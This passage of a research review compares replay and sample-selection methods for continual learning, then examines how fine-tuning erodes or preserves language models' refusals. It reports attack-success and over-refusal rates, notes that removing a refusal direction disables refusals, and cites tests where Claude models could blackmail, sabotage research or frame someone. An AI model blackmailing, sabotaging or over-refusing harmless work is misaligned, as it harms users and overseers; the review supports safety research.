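*Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning* (Isele and Cosgun, 2018) compared four of these ideas on a simulated car that learned to cross five kinds of intersection, with 10,000 training experiences on each. The network did better with an unlimited buffer than networks trained on one intersection each, but it forgot earlier intersections when it used a first-in-first-out buffer of 1,000 experiences.

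Isele and Cosgun then paired a long-term memory with a small first-in-first-out buffer, which ensured that the network still trained on all its new experience. The network still forgot when long-term memories were selected by surprise or by the size of the reward. Selecting them by reservoir sampling or coverage prevented forgetting and worked nearly as well as the unlimited buffer. Isele and Cosgun suggest that surprise failed because the network makes its largest errors on what it has not learned, so a memory full of those experiences contains little of the knowledge it needs to preserve.

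Reservoir sampling did slightly better than coverage in a test where every intersection received equal training. In a second test, the car trained on right turns for 2,000 steps and then on a six-lane crossing for 25,000. Right turns made up only 7% of the experience, so a random sample contained few of them. Coverage kept more, and the car remained better at right turns than with reservoir sampling. Both rules did about equally well on the six-lane crossing. The second test is closer to the marketplace's situation, though it involved only two tasks.

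Coverage depends on a good measure of distance. It did worse than usual when Isele and Cosgun applied it to images of handwritten digits, probably because they lacked a suitable measure. Surprise worked relatively well on those images.

Later work has also found some benefit in storing surprising examples. *SuRe* (2025) tested this on language models with a buffer of 300 sequences. With one replayed sequence for every two new ones, storing surprising sequences gave a final accuracy of 74.2%, compared with 73.4% for the equivalent random rule. With one for every sixteen, accuracy was 68.4%, compared with 66.6%. These modest gains show that Isele and Cosgun's negative result doesn't hold for every kind of learner. *SPRInG* (2026), which adapts language models to individual users, found similarly small differences between storage rules. On one writing task, storing its highest-scoring samples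 gave a text-overlap score of 0.351, compared with 0.335 for random samples. On another, the rules differed little.

Two-part memories have stayed in use longer than any single selection rule. *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* combines a buffer of recent text with a long-term reservoir. *H2C* (2025), a method for predicting the movements of road users, pairs a reservoir with a buffer selected for diverse gradients. A two-part memory also seems sensible for a deployed agent, since the reservoir represents ordinary work and the other buffer can hold unusual cases.

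### Gradient diversity and the smallest singular value

The gradient rule comes from Aljundi, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning*. They start from the requirement that learning a new example should not increase the loss on any old one. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the new example and gᵢ the gradient on old example i. For a small training step, the old loss doesn't rise if

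⟨g, gᵢ⟩ ≥ 0

which means that the two gradients are at most 90 degrees apart. Each old example therefore rules out half of all directions for the update. A buffer that contains only some of the examples permits updates that the full history would forbid, so Aljundi and colleagues look for the examples that leave the smallest permitted region. Because its size is hard to calculate, they instead minimise the sum of the cosines between the stored gradients:

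Σᵢⱼ ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩ / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖gⱼ‖)

Minimising this sum is the same as maximising the variance of the gradients' directions. A greedy version, which uses less computation, compares each new example with ten random ones from the buffer and tends to replace stored examples that have near-duplicates.

Gradient diversity resembles Chowdhary and Johnson's singular-value rule, and both would usually reject the thousandth shipping ticket. But they can select different examples. For example, the learner from earlier scores jobs by speed and safety. If two reviewers rate identical fast jobs, with features (1, 0), at 0.9 and 1.1, and the learner predicts 1 for both, training on the first rating would lower the speed weight and training on the second would raise it. Their gradients point in opposite directions, so the cosine between them is −1. If the learner also mispredicts a job with features (0, 1), that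 job's gradient has a cosine of 0 with either. With room for only two examples, gradient diversity would choose the two fast jobs.

That choice makes sense for protecting past losses. Together, the two fast jobs prevent any change to the speed weight, so neither loss can rise. But they don't constrain the safety weight, so the λ_min of the pair is zero. The singular-value rule would keep one fast job and the safety job, which together determine both weights. Aljundi and colleagues exclude identical inputs with different labels as outliers. Human reviewers often disagree, so an operator who stores their judgements can't exclude such cases so easily.

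The rules also treat well-learned examples differently. When the learner predicts an example's score exactly, the gradient is zero and has no direction, but the example's features are still as informative about the objective as before.

Aljundi and colleagues tested their rule on handwritten digits, divided into five tasks with two digits each. With 300 stored examples, the greedy version reached 82.6% accuracy, compared with 37.5% for random selection. Random selection was a weak baseline, however, because it added every new batch and then deleted examples at random, which steadily reduced the share of old ones. When it was tested on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, its final 1,000 stored images included 849 from the last of the five tasks and 24 from the first three combined.

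Reservoir sampling was a fairer comparison for greedy gradient selection. Aljundi and colleagues tested both on digit tasks, giving one task 2,000 examples and each of the others 200, and varying which task was the large one. Average accuracy was 78.0% with greedy gradient selection and 69.1% with reservoir sampling, which did particularly badly on the under-represented tasks.

Brignac, Lobo and Mahalanobis (2023) did not see this advantage in *Improving Replay Sample Selection and Storage for Less Forgetting in Continual Learning*. On CIFAR-10 with ordinary replay and 200 slots, accuracy was 52.3% with herding, 48.4% with a reservoir and 41.5% with greedy gradient selection. With 5,120 slots, it was 85.6%, 83.2% and 60.4%. When they examined one of the training methods closely, they found that gradient selection filled the buffer with examples from the first task, and later examples were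 rarely different enough to be added. A history stack that fills up too early can fail in a similar way.

Herding wasn't reliably best either. When training also used the model's stored outputs, herding reached only 30.0% with 200 slots, while the reservoir reached 61.2%. Brignac and colleagues conclude that no rule is consistently best. They also say the reservoir favours early tasks, but that claim is less convincing because the reservoir gives every input the same chance of being kept. The shares they report for 200 slots (23.5%, 19%, 16%, 22% and 19.5% for the five tasks) look like ordinary random variation.

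### Storing an example and replaying it

de Bruin, Kober and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Selection in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control*, separate the choice of which experiences to retain from the choice of which retained experiences to train on. A criterion can be good for one purpose and bad for the other. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) replays important experiences more often, using the size of the prediction error as a measure of importance, and beat uniform replay on 41 of 49 Atari games. Isele and Cosgun used the same measure to decide what to keep, and their network forgot. Replaying the wrong example wastes a little training time, whereas deleting the wrong one is permanent.

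If one of the 100 slots holds a bank-account ticket and the agent replays ten random slots with each batch, the ticket appears in only 10% of batches. Choosing examples less randomly can raise that share. Maximally interfered retrieval, for example, makes a trial update on the new data, measures how much the loss on each candidate from the buffer would rise, and replays the candidates with the largest increases. If training on shipping tickets started to damage the agent's handling of bank accounts, this method would be more likely to replay the bank-account ticket, provided that it was still in the buffer.

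*A Benchmark and Empirical Analysis for Replay Strategies in Continual Learning* (Yang, Feng and Chan, 2022) compared eight rules for choosing examples to replay. On CIFAR-10, accuracy ranged from 33.9% to 40.9%, with maximally interfered retrieval the most accurate. That rule was not the most accurate on the other two sets of photographs, and nearly all the rules did equally well on handwritten digits.

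For control problems, de Bruin and colleagues conclude that no available method works in every situation, and they propose choosing one based on what the engineer knows about the problem. De Bruin's thesis, *Sample efficient deep reinforcement learning for control*, uses the same kind of knowledge to estimate the best buffer size. Isele and Cosgun cite an earlier finding by de Bruin that once a controller succeeds consistently, a small first-in-first-out buffer fills with nearly identical successes, and the lack of errors to learn from can make the controller's behaviour unstable. The marketplace knows that a fraudulent account change costs far more than a slow answer, so it could reserve slots for fraudulent account-change requests instead of relying on a general-purpose rule to select them.

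### How much to store

Rolnick and colleagues tested three buffer sizes on their rotating tasks, using reservoir sampling over 900 million frames of experience. The table gives the average score over the whole run.

| Buffer | Finding objects | Collecting objects | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
| 5 million frames | 30.33 | 8.00 | 18.07 |
| 50 million frames | 30.82 | 7.99 | 18.21 |
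| 450 million frames | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |

The smallest buffer stored less than 1% of the experience and prevented nearly all the forgetting. But each task supplied about a third of the frames, so even this buffer held more than a million frames from each task. The experiment is good evidence that a learner needs to store only a small fraction of its experience of common tasks, but it doesn't show that a small reservoir protects rare ones.

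More memory can also slow new learning. Liu (2017), in *The Effects of Memory Replay in Reinforcement Learning*, showed mathematically that too much or too little memory slows a simple learner. *Forget Forgetting* (2025) reports that a large buffer of images greatly reduces forgetting but weakens the training signal from new tasks. Rolnick and colleagues largely avoided this problem by always including new experience in training. When they trained on replayed experience alone, a task introduced late in the sequence was harder to learn because it made up a smaller part of the buffer.

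*Forget About It* (2025) measured this trade-off in a language model trained on mathematics and then on law. Replayed mathematics examples made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the input. Compared with a method that used no replay, accuracy was 2.3, 2.7 and 3.5 points higher on mathematics and 0.7, 1.4 and 1.7 points lower on law. The stored examples took up only 0.36 megabytes, so disk space is rarely the limit for text, and an operator can keep an archive much larger than the set the model trains on.

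Brignac and colleagues set the buffer size with a method that resembles the rank condition. For each class of images, they form a matrix from the data, count its eigenvalues above 1, and store that many images. The count roughly measures how many independent images the class contains. It averaged 248 per class for CIFAR-10 and 50 for CIFAR-100, which has more classes with fewer images in each. The count depends on how the pixels are scaled, as λ_min depends on the units of its features, and it doesn't indicate which images to keep.

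### When replay increases forgetting

*Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* (Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) proves that replaying old examples can make a linear model forget more, even when the data has no noise and a single set of weights solves every task. When many sets of weights fit the current data, gradient descent converges to the one closest to where it started. Replaying an old example changes which one that is, and the new weights may be worse for old examples that the learner doesn't replay.

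Suppose a job's score depends on speed, safety and politeness. The learner fits the scores of two old jobs exactly, A with features (1, 0, 0) and B with features (0.4, 1, 0.2). It then gets a new job with features (0, 1, 0), which scores 1 point higher than it predicted.

| Replayed jobs | Smallest change to the weights | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| B | (−2, 1, −1) | 2 | 0 |
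| A and B | (0, 1, −5) | 0 | 0 |

Replaying B repairs B but causes an error twice as large on A. Replaying both A and B removes all the errors, because the three jobs are linearly independent and determine the three weights. Replaying B alone does harm because it leaves some weights undetermined, so in this simple case meeting the rank condition would have prevented the harm.

Mahdaviyeh and colleagues also proved that for some pairs of tasks, replaying randomly chosen examples increases forgetting on average. This can't happen if the model would forget nothing without replay. With two tasks, it also can't happen on average over possible true weights if the tasks are different enough. Tasks are different enough if the smallest angle between the sets of weight changes that leave each task's predictions unchanged is at least 45 degrees.

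In experiments with small neural networks, replaying two old examples increased forgetting when a network learned to tell the digit 0 from 6 and then 1 from 7. In that order, replay helped only with four or more examples. When the network learned 0 and 1 first and then 6 and 7, replay always helped. The results show that an operator should test a small buffer before relying on it, but they don't suggest that ordinary replay usually does harm, because these networks and buffers were tiny.

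Replaying all past data doesn't always prevent forgetting. In *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning*, Ding, Xu and Ji (2026) studied a two-layer network that retrains on all past data whenever a new task arrives. Each input contains a useful signal and random noise. They proved that the network can learn a task and later forget it if the noise it memorises from all the data outweighs the accumulated signal for that task. Another task adds to this signal in proportion to the cube of its own signal strength, multiplied by the similarity between the two tasks, so halving its signal strength cuts its contribution to an eighth.

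In a simulation by Ding and colleagues with weak signals and almost unrelated tasks, the network forgot the first task despite full replay. Making the tasks more similar reduced the forgetting. A rare safety requirement that resembles nothing else in the agent's work may therefore be vulnerable to forgetting even if the operator keeps every example of it. Ding and colleagues also found that learning tasks with stronger signals first can help, but a deployed system can't choose the order in which customers bring it tasks.

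Replay also has mixed effects in reinforcement learning for language models. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) replayed a model's successful attempts at problems. In three of its tests, replay changed the share of problems solved on the first attempt by +3.2, +26.8 and −0.9 percentage points. In the third test, the share solved within 64 attempts still rose by 8.1 points.

### Why retained skills don't establish the objective

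Most of these experiments measure accuracy or reward on old tasks. An average over past work can hide a serious change in how an agent handles rare cases. If the marketplace's agent mishandled all 20 bank-account tickets and nothing else, its accuracy on the 10,000 tickets would fall by only 0.2 percentage points.

Measures of forgetting can mislead in another way, because they count only what a model once learned and then lost. In one of Brignac and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a model using gradient selection with 5,120 slots showed almost no forgetting (0.05 points) but had an accuracy of only 19.7%, because it had kept the first of five tasks and learned almost nothing afterwards.

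A more basic limit is that testing on the buffer can detect only forgetting that shows up in the stored data. *Replay on Demand* (2026), which increases replay whenever a language model's loss on stored text rises above the original model's loss, acknowledges this limit. If the buffer contains no bank-account tickets, the loss can stay flat while the agent stops asking for identification. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) also uses a thought experiment to show that a learner can forget how to handle inputs it has never seen, if it could once handle them by generalising from others. The agent might have checked identities correctly from the start without ever training on such a request, in which case no storage rule could have kept an example.

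Even if a model retains its behaviour perfectly, that doesn't show why the behaviour was right. *Forgetting in Language Models* eliminated forgetting in a small experiment by replaying text the model had generated. This method takes few resources and preserves what a model does, but it adds no evidence about what people wanted. If the model already undervalued identity checks, replaying its own text would preserve that error. CLEAR's penalty for departing from earlier outputs has the same limitation, and Rolnick and colleagues note that some changes require a learner to forget old behaviour selectively.

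A stored example helps recover the objective only if it includes a judgement or reward as well as the model's response. A buffer of 100 shipping tickets could preserve the agent's ability to answer shipping questions almost perfectly. Adding one ticket in which a reviewer rejected a bank-account change made without an identity check might barely affect the retention score, but it would rule out every objective that gives identity checks no weight.

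## Replay and safety behaviour in fine-tuned language models

### Stored answers and stored logits

What an operator stores with a prompt affects how the model behaves after replay, as well as what the record can later reveal about the objective. A buffer can hold an approved answer to each prompt, or it can hold the outputs of an earlier version of the model. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared the two on the 500 prompts and three tasks described earlier. Their training loss was

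L = L_task + β · L_answers + α · L_logits

L_answers is low when the model gives a high probability to the stored answers. L_logits is the mean squared difference between the model's current logits and those of the original model, where logits are the scores a model gives every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. Setting α and β each to 0 or 1 gives four ways to train.

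They measured the attack success rate on 240 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set. They measured the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, on 500 hard prompts from OR-Bench that sound dangerous but aren't. The table gives averages over three task orders, in per cent.

| Training | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: attack success | Llama: over-refusal |
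|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| New tasks only | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| With stored answers | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| With stored logits | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| With both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

Training on stored answers almost eliminated harmful compliance in Mistral, but the model then refused two-thirds of the hard harmless prompts. Training on stored logits kept its behaviour close to the original model's. The contrast was less clear in Llama, because the original model already refused most of the hard harmless prompts. On XSTest, an easier set of harmless requests, Llama's over-refusal rate rose from 4.8% to 24.9% with stored answers but was 4.5% with stored logits.

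The way Ruellan and Benavides-Prado built the buffer probably explains much of this. They included a harmful prompt only if the original model already refused it. When training begins, the model's logits are the original model's logits, so L_logits is zero until the new tasks start to change the model. After that, it can only pull the model back towards the original logits. The stored refusals came from a separate dataset, and the original model wouldn't have written them word for word. L_answers therefore pushes the model towards them from the first step, and the effect spreads to harmful requests that the original model would have answered.

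Training on a reference model's stored logits preserves its faults, just as replaying a model's own text does. Mistral initially complied with about half of the harmful requests, and training on its stored logits preserved most of that compliance. In Llama, training on the new tasks also reduced over-refusal from 72.4% to 11.1%, but using stored logits brought it back to 74.9%. Replaying a reviewer's corrected answers would train the model against such faults.

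The order of the tasks also mattered. When Llama trained on science questions first, its attack success rate rose only from 5.8% to 10.4%. In the two orders that ended with science questions, the final rate averaged 47.7%. This pattern is consistent with recency drift, although the tasks weren't directly about safety. Training on three successive batches of code also raised the rate, by 17.5 points in Mistral and 22.9 in Llama, so the damage didn't require a variety of tasks.

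The contrast between stored answers and stored logits held across three random seeds and in a single task order on a third model, Gemma. A method that stores no examples had a similar trade-off in Llama. It projects the weight updates onto directions associated with safety training, and it lowered attack success from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised over-refusal from 11.1% to 43.7%. The same setting didn't reduce attack success in Mistral.

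### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

Training on one prompt changes a model's output on other prompts, especially those the network processes similarly. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) measured this similarity during safety training and found that it stayed high between toxic prompts and harmless prompts that merely look toxic. Repeated training on refusals therefore raised the chance of refusing both. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, the probability of refusing even ordinary prompts reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training.

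Increasing the share of harmless examples in the buffer can reduce over-refusal. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried a buffer of 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts instead of 350 harmful and 150 harmless, training Mistral on both stored answers and stored logits. In one task order, over-refusal fell from 58.8% to 48.0% while attack success rose from 8.3% to 13.8%. In another, over-refusal fell from 64.6% to 50.0% and attack success rose from 6.7% to 7.9%. Two task orders on one model are too few to identify the best ratio, and the researchers didn't vary the buffer's size.

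The information matrix shows roughly why the mix of harmful and harmless requests matters. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse depends on two features: whether a request mentions something dangerous, and whether answering it would do harm. Harmful requests have features (1, 1), and harmless requests that sound dangerous have features (1, 0). With 500 harmful requests and no harmless ones, λ_min is 0 because the data determine only the sum of the two weights. A model that refuses every request that mentions something dangerous would fit them perfectly. With 350 harmful and 150 harmless requests, λ_min is 67, and with 250 of each it is 95. The example shows why a buffer needs contrasting cases, but it can't be used to choose the ratio because a real network has far more than two features.

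The wording of the stored answer also affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on safety examples that contained a refusal statement, the reason for refusing, or both. With 1,024 examples, the model trained on statements alone helped with 24% of the harmless requests in XSTest, compared with 71% for reasons alone and 36% for both. Storing only the reasons made the model only slightly less safe, with compliance on one set of harmful requests at 3%, compared with 1% for statements alone. When the model was trained on statements alone, the share of harmless requests it helped with fell from 48% with 256 examples to 16% with 2,048.

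For the marketplace, "The sender hasn't shown that they own this account" is a better answer to store with a fraudulent request to change a bank account than "I can't help with that." They should be stored alongside a similar request from a seller who did provide identification, and the helpful reply that seller received.

### The internal refusal direction

An operator could try to monitor a model's internal state instead of testing its answers after each update. Earlier research found that refusal in many models depends heavily on one direction in their activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers. Researchers calculate this direction by subtracting the average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful prompts. Removing it makes the models almost completely stop refusing.

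Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested whether preserving this direction preserves safety. They measured the cosine of the angle between each trained model's direction and the original one. A cosine of 1 means the direction hasn't changed. In Mistral, training with stored logits gave a cosine of 0.976 and an attack success rate of 46.7%, while training with stored answers gave 0.718 and 1.0%. Training on the new tasks alone gave 0.737 and 69.6%. The direction had therefore rotated by almost the same amount in the safest and least safe of these models.

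The researchers also removed each trained model's own refusal direction and counted how many refusals disappeared. In Llama, this eliminated 71% of refusals after training with stored logits but only 6% after training with stored answers. The model trained with stored answers still refused, but mostly without using the extracted direction. It may have used several directions, or a single one that is easier to find at another layer, since the researchers examined only one layer per model. An unchanged refusal direction is therefore evidence that a model still resembles its earlier version, but it is evidence of safety only if the earlier version was safe.

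### A comparison of continual-learning methods

Stored logits performed much better in an earlier study that used a safer reference model. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that lets customers fine-tune its language model on their own data. The company first trains the model on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful prompts with refusals and half harmless prompts that look harmful. A customer then supplies data for mathematics, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, or writing code.

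Researchers adapted six continual-learning methods to preserve a model's safety training when customers fine-tune it. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, for LLaMA2-7B after fine-tuning on customer data that contained nothing harmful.

| Method | What it retains | Mathematics | Reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Nothing | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 |
| Dark experience replay | Safety prompts with the safe model's logits | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
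| Refresh learning | Safety prompts with refusals | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| A-GEM | Safety examples, used only to restrict updates | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Learning without forgetting | The safe model's internal states on the customer's data | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| MagMax | The safe model's weights, merged in afterwards | 16.0 | 2.2 | 9.3 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | The safe model's weights, with a penalty for changing important ones | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 |

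The three methods that stored safety examples kept the attack success rate below 2% on every task. Refresh learning reduced accuracy on film reviews from 95.4% to 87.3%. Elastic weight consolidation reduced the score on one coding test from 20.7% to 8.5% and still left a high attack success rate after training on mathematics.

Dark experience replay is the same stored-logits method that left Mistral's attack success rate at 46.7% in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment. The reference model is the most likely reason for the difference, since Alssum and colleagues copied the logits of a model that had just been trained to refuse. When they repeated the procedure on a version of Mistral, with harmful examples making up 10% of the customer's data, attack success was 7.1%, compared with 83.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. The two experiments also used different tasks and test requests, so the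 reference model may not explain the whole gap.

Harmful customer data exposed a weakness in A-GEM. Like the gradient-diversity rule for choosing a buffer, A-GEM starts from the requirement that an update should not raise the loss on old examples. If the gradient g on the customer's data conflicts with the average gradient s on the stored safety examples (g·s < 0), it removes the conflicting part:

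g ← g − (g·s / ‖s‖²) s

With 10% harmful data, A-GEM's attack success rate rose to between 6.8% and 16.6%, depending on the task, while dark experience replay's stayed below 6%. A-GEM's projection prevents a small step from raising the average loss on the stored examples, but it doesn't repair existing damage. Dark experience replay's stored logits keep pulling the model back towards the reference while it differs from it.

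Learning without forgetting stores no safety examples and compares the two models only on the customer's data. The method therefore depends on that data being suitable for the check. Alssum and colleagues report the same attack success rates for it with clean data and with 10% harmful data on all three tasks, which may be a copying error. In the mathematics test, the rate rose to 55.6% when the harmful share reached 20%, compared with 3.5% for dark experience replay. In March, the marketplace's shipping tickets would provide no check on identity requests.

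Dark experience replay again increased over-refusal. When 10% of the data was harmful, the model refused 9% to 16% of harmless prompts, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Its buffer could be very small, however. In the mathematics test with 10% harmful data, attack success was 2.3% with 250 stored examples and 3.5% with 50. Refusing blatantly harmful requests is a fairly uniform behaviour, so 50 examples may be enough to preserve it. I would not expect 50 to preserve an objective with many considerations that sometimes conflict.

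### Why the most surprising new examples can do the most damage

An operator can also protect earlier training by leaving out some new examples. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* selects examples by the size of their gradients, meaning how strongly each one would change the model's weights. In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned two models on 3,000 of 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, chosen in three ways. These are the resulting attack success rates, in per cent.

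| Examples used | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Gradients closest to the median | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Random | 12.7 | 9.8 |
| Largest gradients | 18.4 | 15.1 |

Many of the examples with the largest gradients were classification tasks and questions with very short answers, which averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 in the moderate group and 201.7 among the smallest gradients. These examples weren't harmful or unusual in subject. Their average loss of 5.23 per token means the model gave a typical token of the expected answer a probability of about 0.5%, compared with about 10% for the moderate group. A model that has learned to answer in full, explanatory sentences gives a one-word answer like "Positive" a very low probability, so training on it requires a large change.

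The paper proposes that such changes undo part of the model's alignment training and move it back towards the pretrained model, which had learned to predict text but not to refuse. Consistent with this, training on large-gradient examples left both models' output probabilities closer to those of their pretrained versions, and further from those of their aligned versions, than training on moderate-gradient examples did. The paper also tested more directly whether the gradients point from the aligned weights towards the pretrained ones, but found only modest correlations in some parts of the final layer and none in the middle layers.

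Within each batch, the full method drops examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the batch average, calculates gradients for the rest, and trains on the 20% of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median. Over a sequence of four tasks, this cut the average attack success rate from 36.7% to 10.2% in Qwen-2.5, from 44.2% to 18.3% in Llama-3.1 and from 16.6% to 6.0% in the smaller Qwen3-4B. Some of the benefit came from training on less data, since training on a random selection also lowered the rates, to 31.1%, 31.9% and 11.8%. Average task scores were about the same as or better than with ordinary fine-tuning, but training took about 50% longer.

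Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, was much less effective, reducing the rate in Qwen-2.5 only to 31.2%. It shortens the combined step for a batch, but examples with large gradients still largely determine the step's direction.

This filter conflicts with the advice to keep rare, informative cases. In the speed-and-safety example, the learner with a safety weight of 0 made small errors on fast jobs and a large one on the purely safety-related job. That job has by far the largest gradient, so a filter that prefers typical gradients would discard the only case that could correct the safety weight. It might also discard a reviewer's short note rejecting a bank-account change. An operator could apply the filter only to routine task data, not to people's corrections, but the paper doesn't test this. Its method needs no stored safety examples, and its experiments measure how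 well a model keeps its existing alignment, not whether it can learn a correction.

### Learning preferences in sequence

Developers also use human judgements to train behaviours other than refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train the language model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. If people's preferences change or a new subject comes up, the simplest approach is to retrain on all the old and new human comparisons of answers. In *CPPO*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024) looked for an alternative for developers who no longer have the old data.

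CPPO keeps the previous version of the language model instead of old examples. For each sampled answer x, it adds a penalty of

(log P_new(x) − log P_old(x))²

for changing the probability of that answer. The strength of the penalty varies. If the model was likely to give an answer that scores highly, CPPO strengthens the penalty to preserve the behaviour. If the model was likely to give an answer that scores badly, CPPO weakens it so that the model can change. This selective copying avoids the problem with Mistral's stored logits, where the good and bad habits of the reference model were preserved together, as long as the reward model can distinguish them.

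Zhang and colleagues trained a small model in two stages, first to summarise online posts about relationships, then posts on other subjects. They scored the summaries with a separate reward model trained on all the comparisons. After the second stage, the average score was 3.21 with CPPO, 2.61 with the standard algorithm and 2.67 with retraining on both sets of data. On relationship posts, CPPO's score rose by 0.16 during the second stage, while the standard algorithm's fell by 0.08.

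The reward model also forgot some of its earlier training. Its scores matched 74.4% of people's choices about relationship posts after the first stage, but only 69.7% after training on the second set of comparisons. With a penalty on changes to important weights, agreement fell only to 72.0%. This drop is closer to drift in an objective than a change in refusal rates is, because the language model is trained to increase the reward model's score. CPPO then uses this drifting reward model to determine which old behaviour to keep.

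*LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer sequence of six preference datasets, covering helpfulness, harmlessness, following instructions and truthfulness. Its method stores old comparisons in a buffer of fixed size. After each dataset, it adds a random 20% of the new comparisons and removes the oldest ones if the buffer is full, so it has the same weakness as a first-in-first-out buffer.

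Li and colleagues also give more weight to comparisons the model predicts poorly. They multiply the usual loss, −log p, by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model implies for the answer that people preferred. The multiplier is 0.01 at p = 0.9, 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.81 at p = 0.1, so comparisons the model already gets right contribute little to replay. The drawback is that a mislabelled comparison gets a large multiplier for as long as the model correctly gives its label a low probability. This weighting emphasises surprising examples, while the gradient filter removes them. Both could be right, because the weighting applies to people's preferences, including old ones the model may have forgotten, and the filter applies to new task data in an unfamiliar format.

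After each dataset, LifeAlign's second component removes small, noisy parts of the weight update, then halves the part that overlaps with earlier updates and adds the result to the model.

After training on all six datasets was finished, a language model scored each method's answers. LifeAlign scored 57.4, compared with 49.1 for ordinary replay, 46.1 for CPPO and 57.0 for training on all the datasets at once. With ordinary replay, scores on earlier datasets fell by an average of 6.7 points after training on later ones, while with LifeAlign they rose by 1.3.

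Most of this improvement came from changing how the weight updates were merged. Earlier scores fell by 7.0 points with neither component, by 4.5 points with only the new loss function, and hardly at all with only the new merging method. Li and colleagues didn't test other rules for choosing which comparisons to store, so their results provide little guidance on which ones to keep.

### Storing reasons as well as cases

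A stored case can record only what someone did, or also why they did it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, provide the best evidence on how the two differ. They trained versions of Anthropic's Claude models and tested them in fictional situations where a model could reach a goal unethically, such as by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Before this training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of the tests.

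They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations, which reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses to similar situations, using instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its values, and removed those instructions before training. The AI still behaved well in every example but explained its reasons more fully, and the rate fell to about 3%. Expanding this dataset to about 85 million tokens reduced the rate to about 1%.

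A much smaller dataset contained 3 million tokens of conversations in which the AI advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma. Although the AI never faced the dilemma itself, training on this advice produced the same improvement as the 85 million tokens of more similar situations. It also gave the best overall result in a broader automated audit. As the final step in preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

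These results suggest that reasons generalise better than examples of good conduct alone, but they don't isolate the effect of reasons. The rewritten answers were probably better in other ways too, such as being more careful or more consistent with one another. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why several of their methods work. *Refuse without Refusal* also suggests that training on reasons helps, but it used a much smaller model and a narrower test.

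For a continual learner, a stored reason could also reduce ambiguity about the objective. A ticket that shows an agent declining to change a bank account is consistent with several rules, including "never change bank accounts" and "ask for identification first". A reviewer's note that the seller hadn't provided identification rules out the first, at least as the rule the reviewer had in mind. However, it matters who wrote the reason. Claude wrote the reasons in these experiments, so they are evidence of how Claude interpreted the constitution. If the marketplace let its own agent write the explanations for its tickets, it might store plausible reasons that no reviewer had endorsed.

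Nobody has shown that stored reasons protect a model from months of unrelated work. Kutasov and colleagues trained several versions of a smaller Claude model with reinforcement learning and found that the benefits of constitutional documents persisted. But that training targeted harmlessness, so it rewarded much the same conduct that the documents encouraged. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* says its tests didn't cover whether improvements in alignment survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The marketplace's agent would face that kind of training if it were rewarded throughout March for closing shipping tickets quickly.

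### What refusal rates leave undetermined

Most of the replay and filtering experiments used models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters and measured whether they complied with a fixed list of requests. Automated judges scored the answers. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado didn't have people check those scores, and they didn't test attackers who adapt their requests to get around refusals. Deployed models in late 2026 are far more capable and often work as agents over many steps, so the exact percentages probably won't apply to them. The contrast between stored answers and stored logits seems more likely to apply, because it follows from what each loss rewards.

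A low attack success rate is also weak evidence about how a model weighs safety against other goals, for the same reason that one-sided preference comparisons are. Hard harmless prompts are more informative because they are closer to the point where refusing stops being worthwhile. But they mostly test whether the model recognises that a request is harmless, not what it does when helping has both real benefits and real risks.

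Different objectives can also produce the same rates. One model might avoid harming people, while another avoids answers that a reviewer would criticise. Both would refuse the harmful requests in HarmBench and help with the harmless ones in XSTest. They would differ on a request whose harm a reviewer wouldn't notice, but these tests weren't designed to include such requests. The tests by Kutasov and colleagues come closer to distinguishing such objectives because the model has a goal that conflicts with ethical conduct, but they too measure its behaviour in a limited set of situations.

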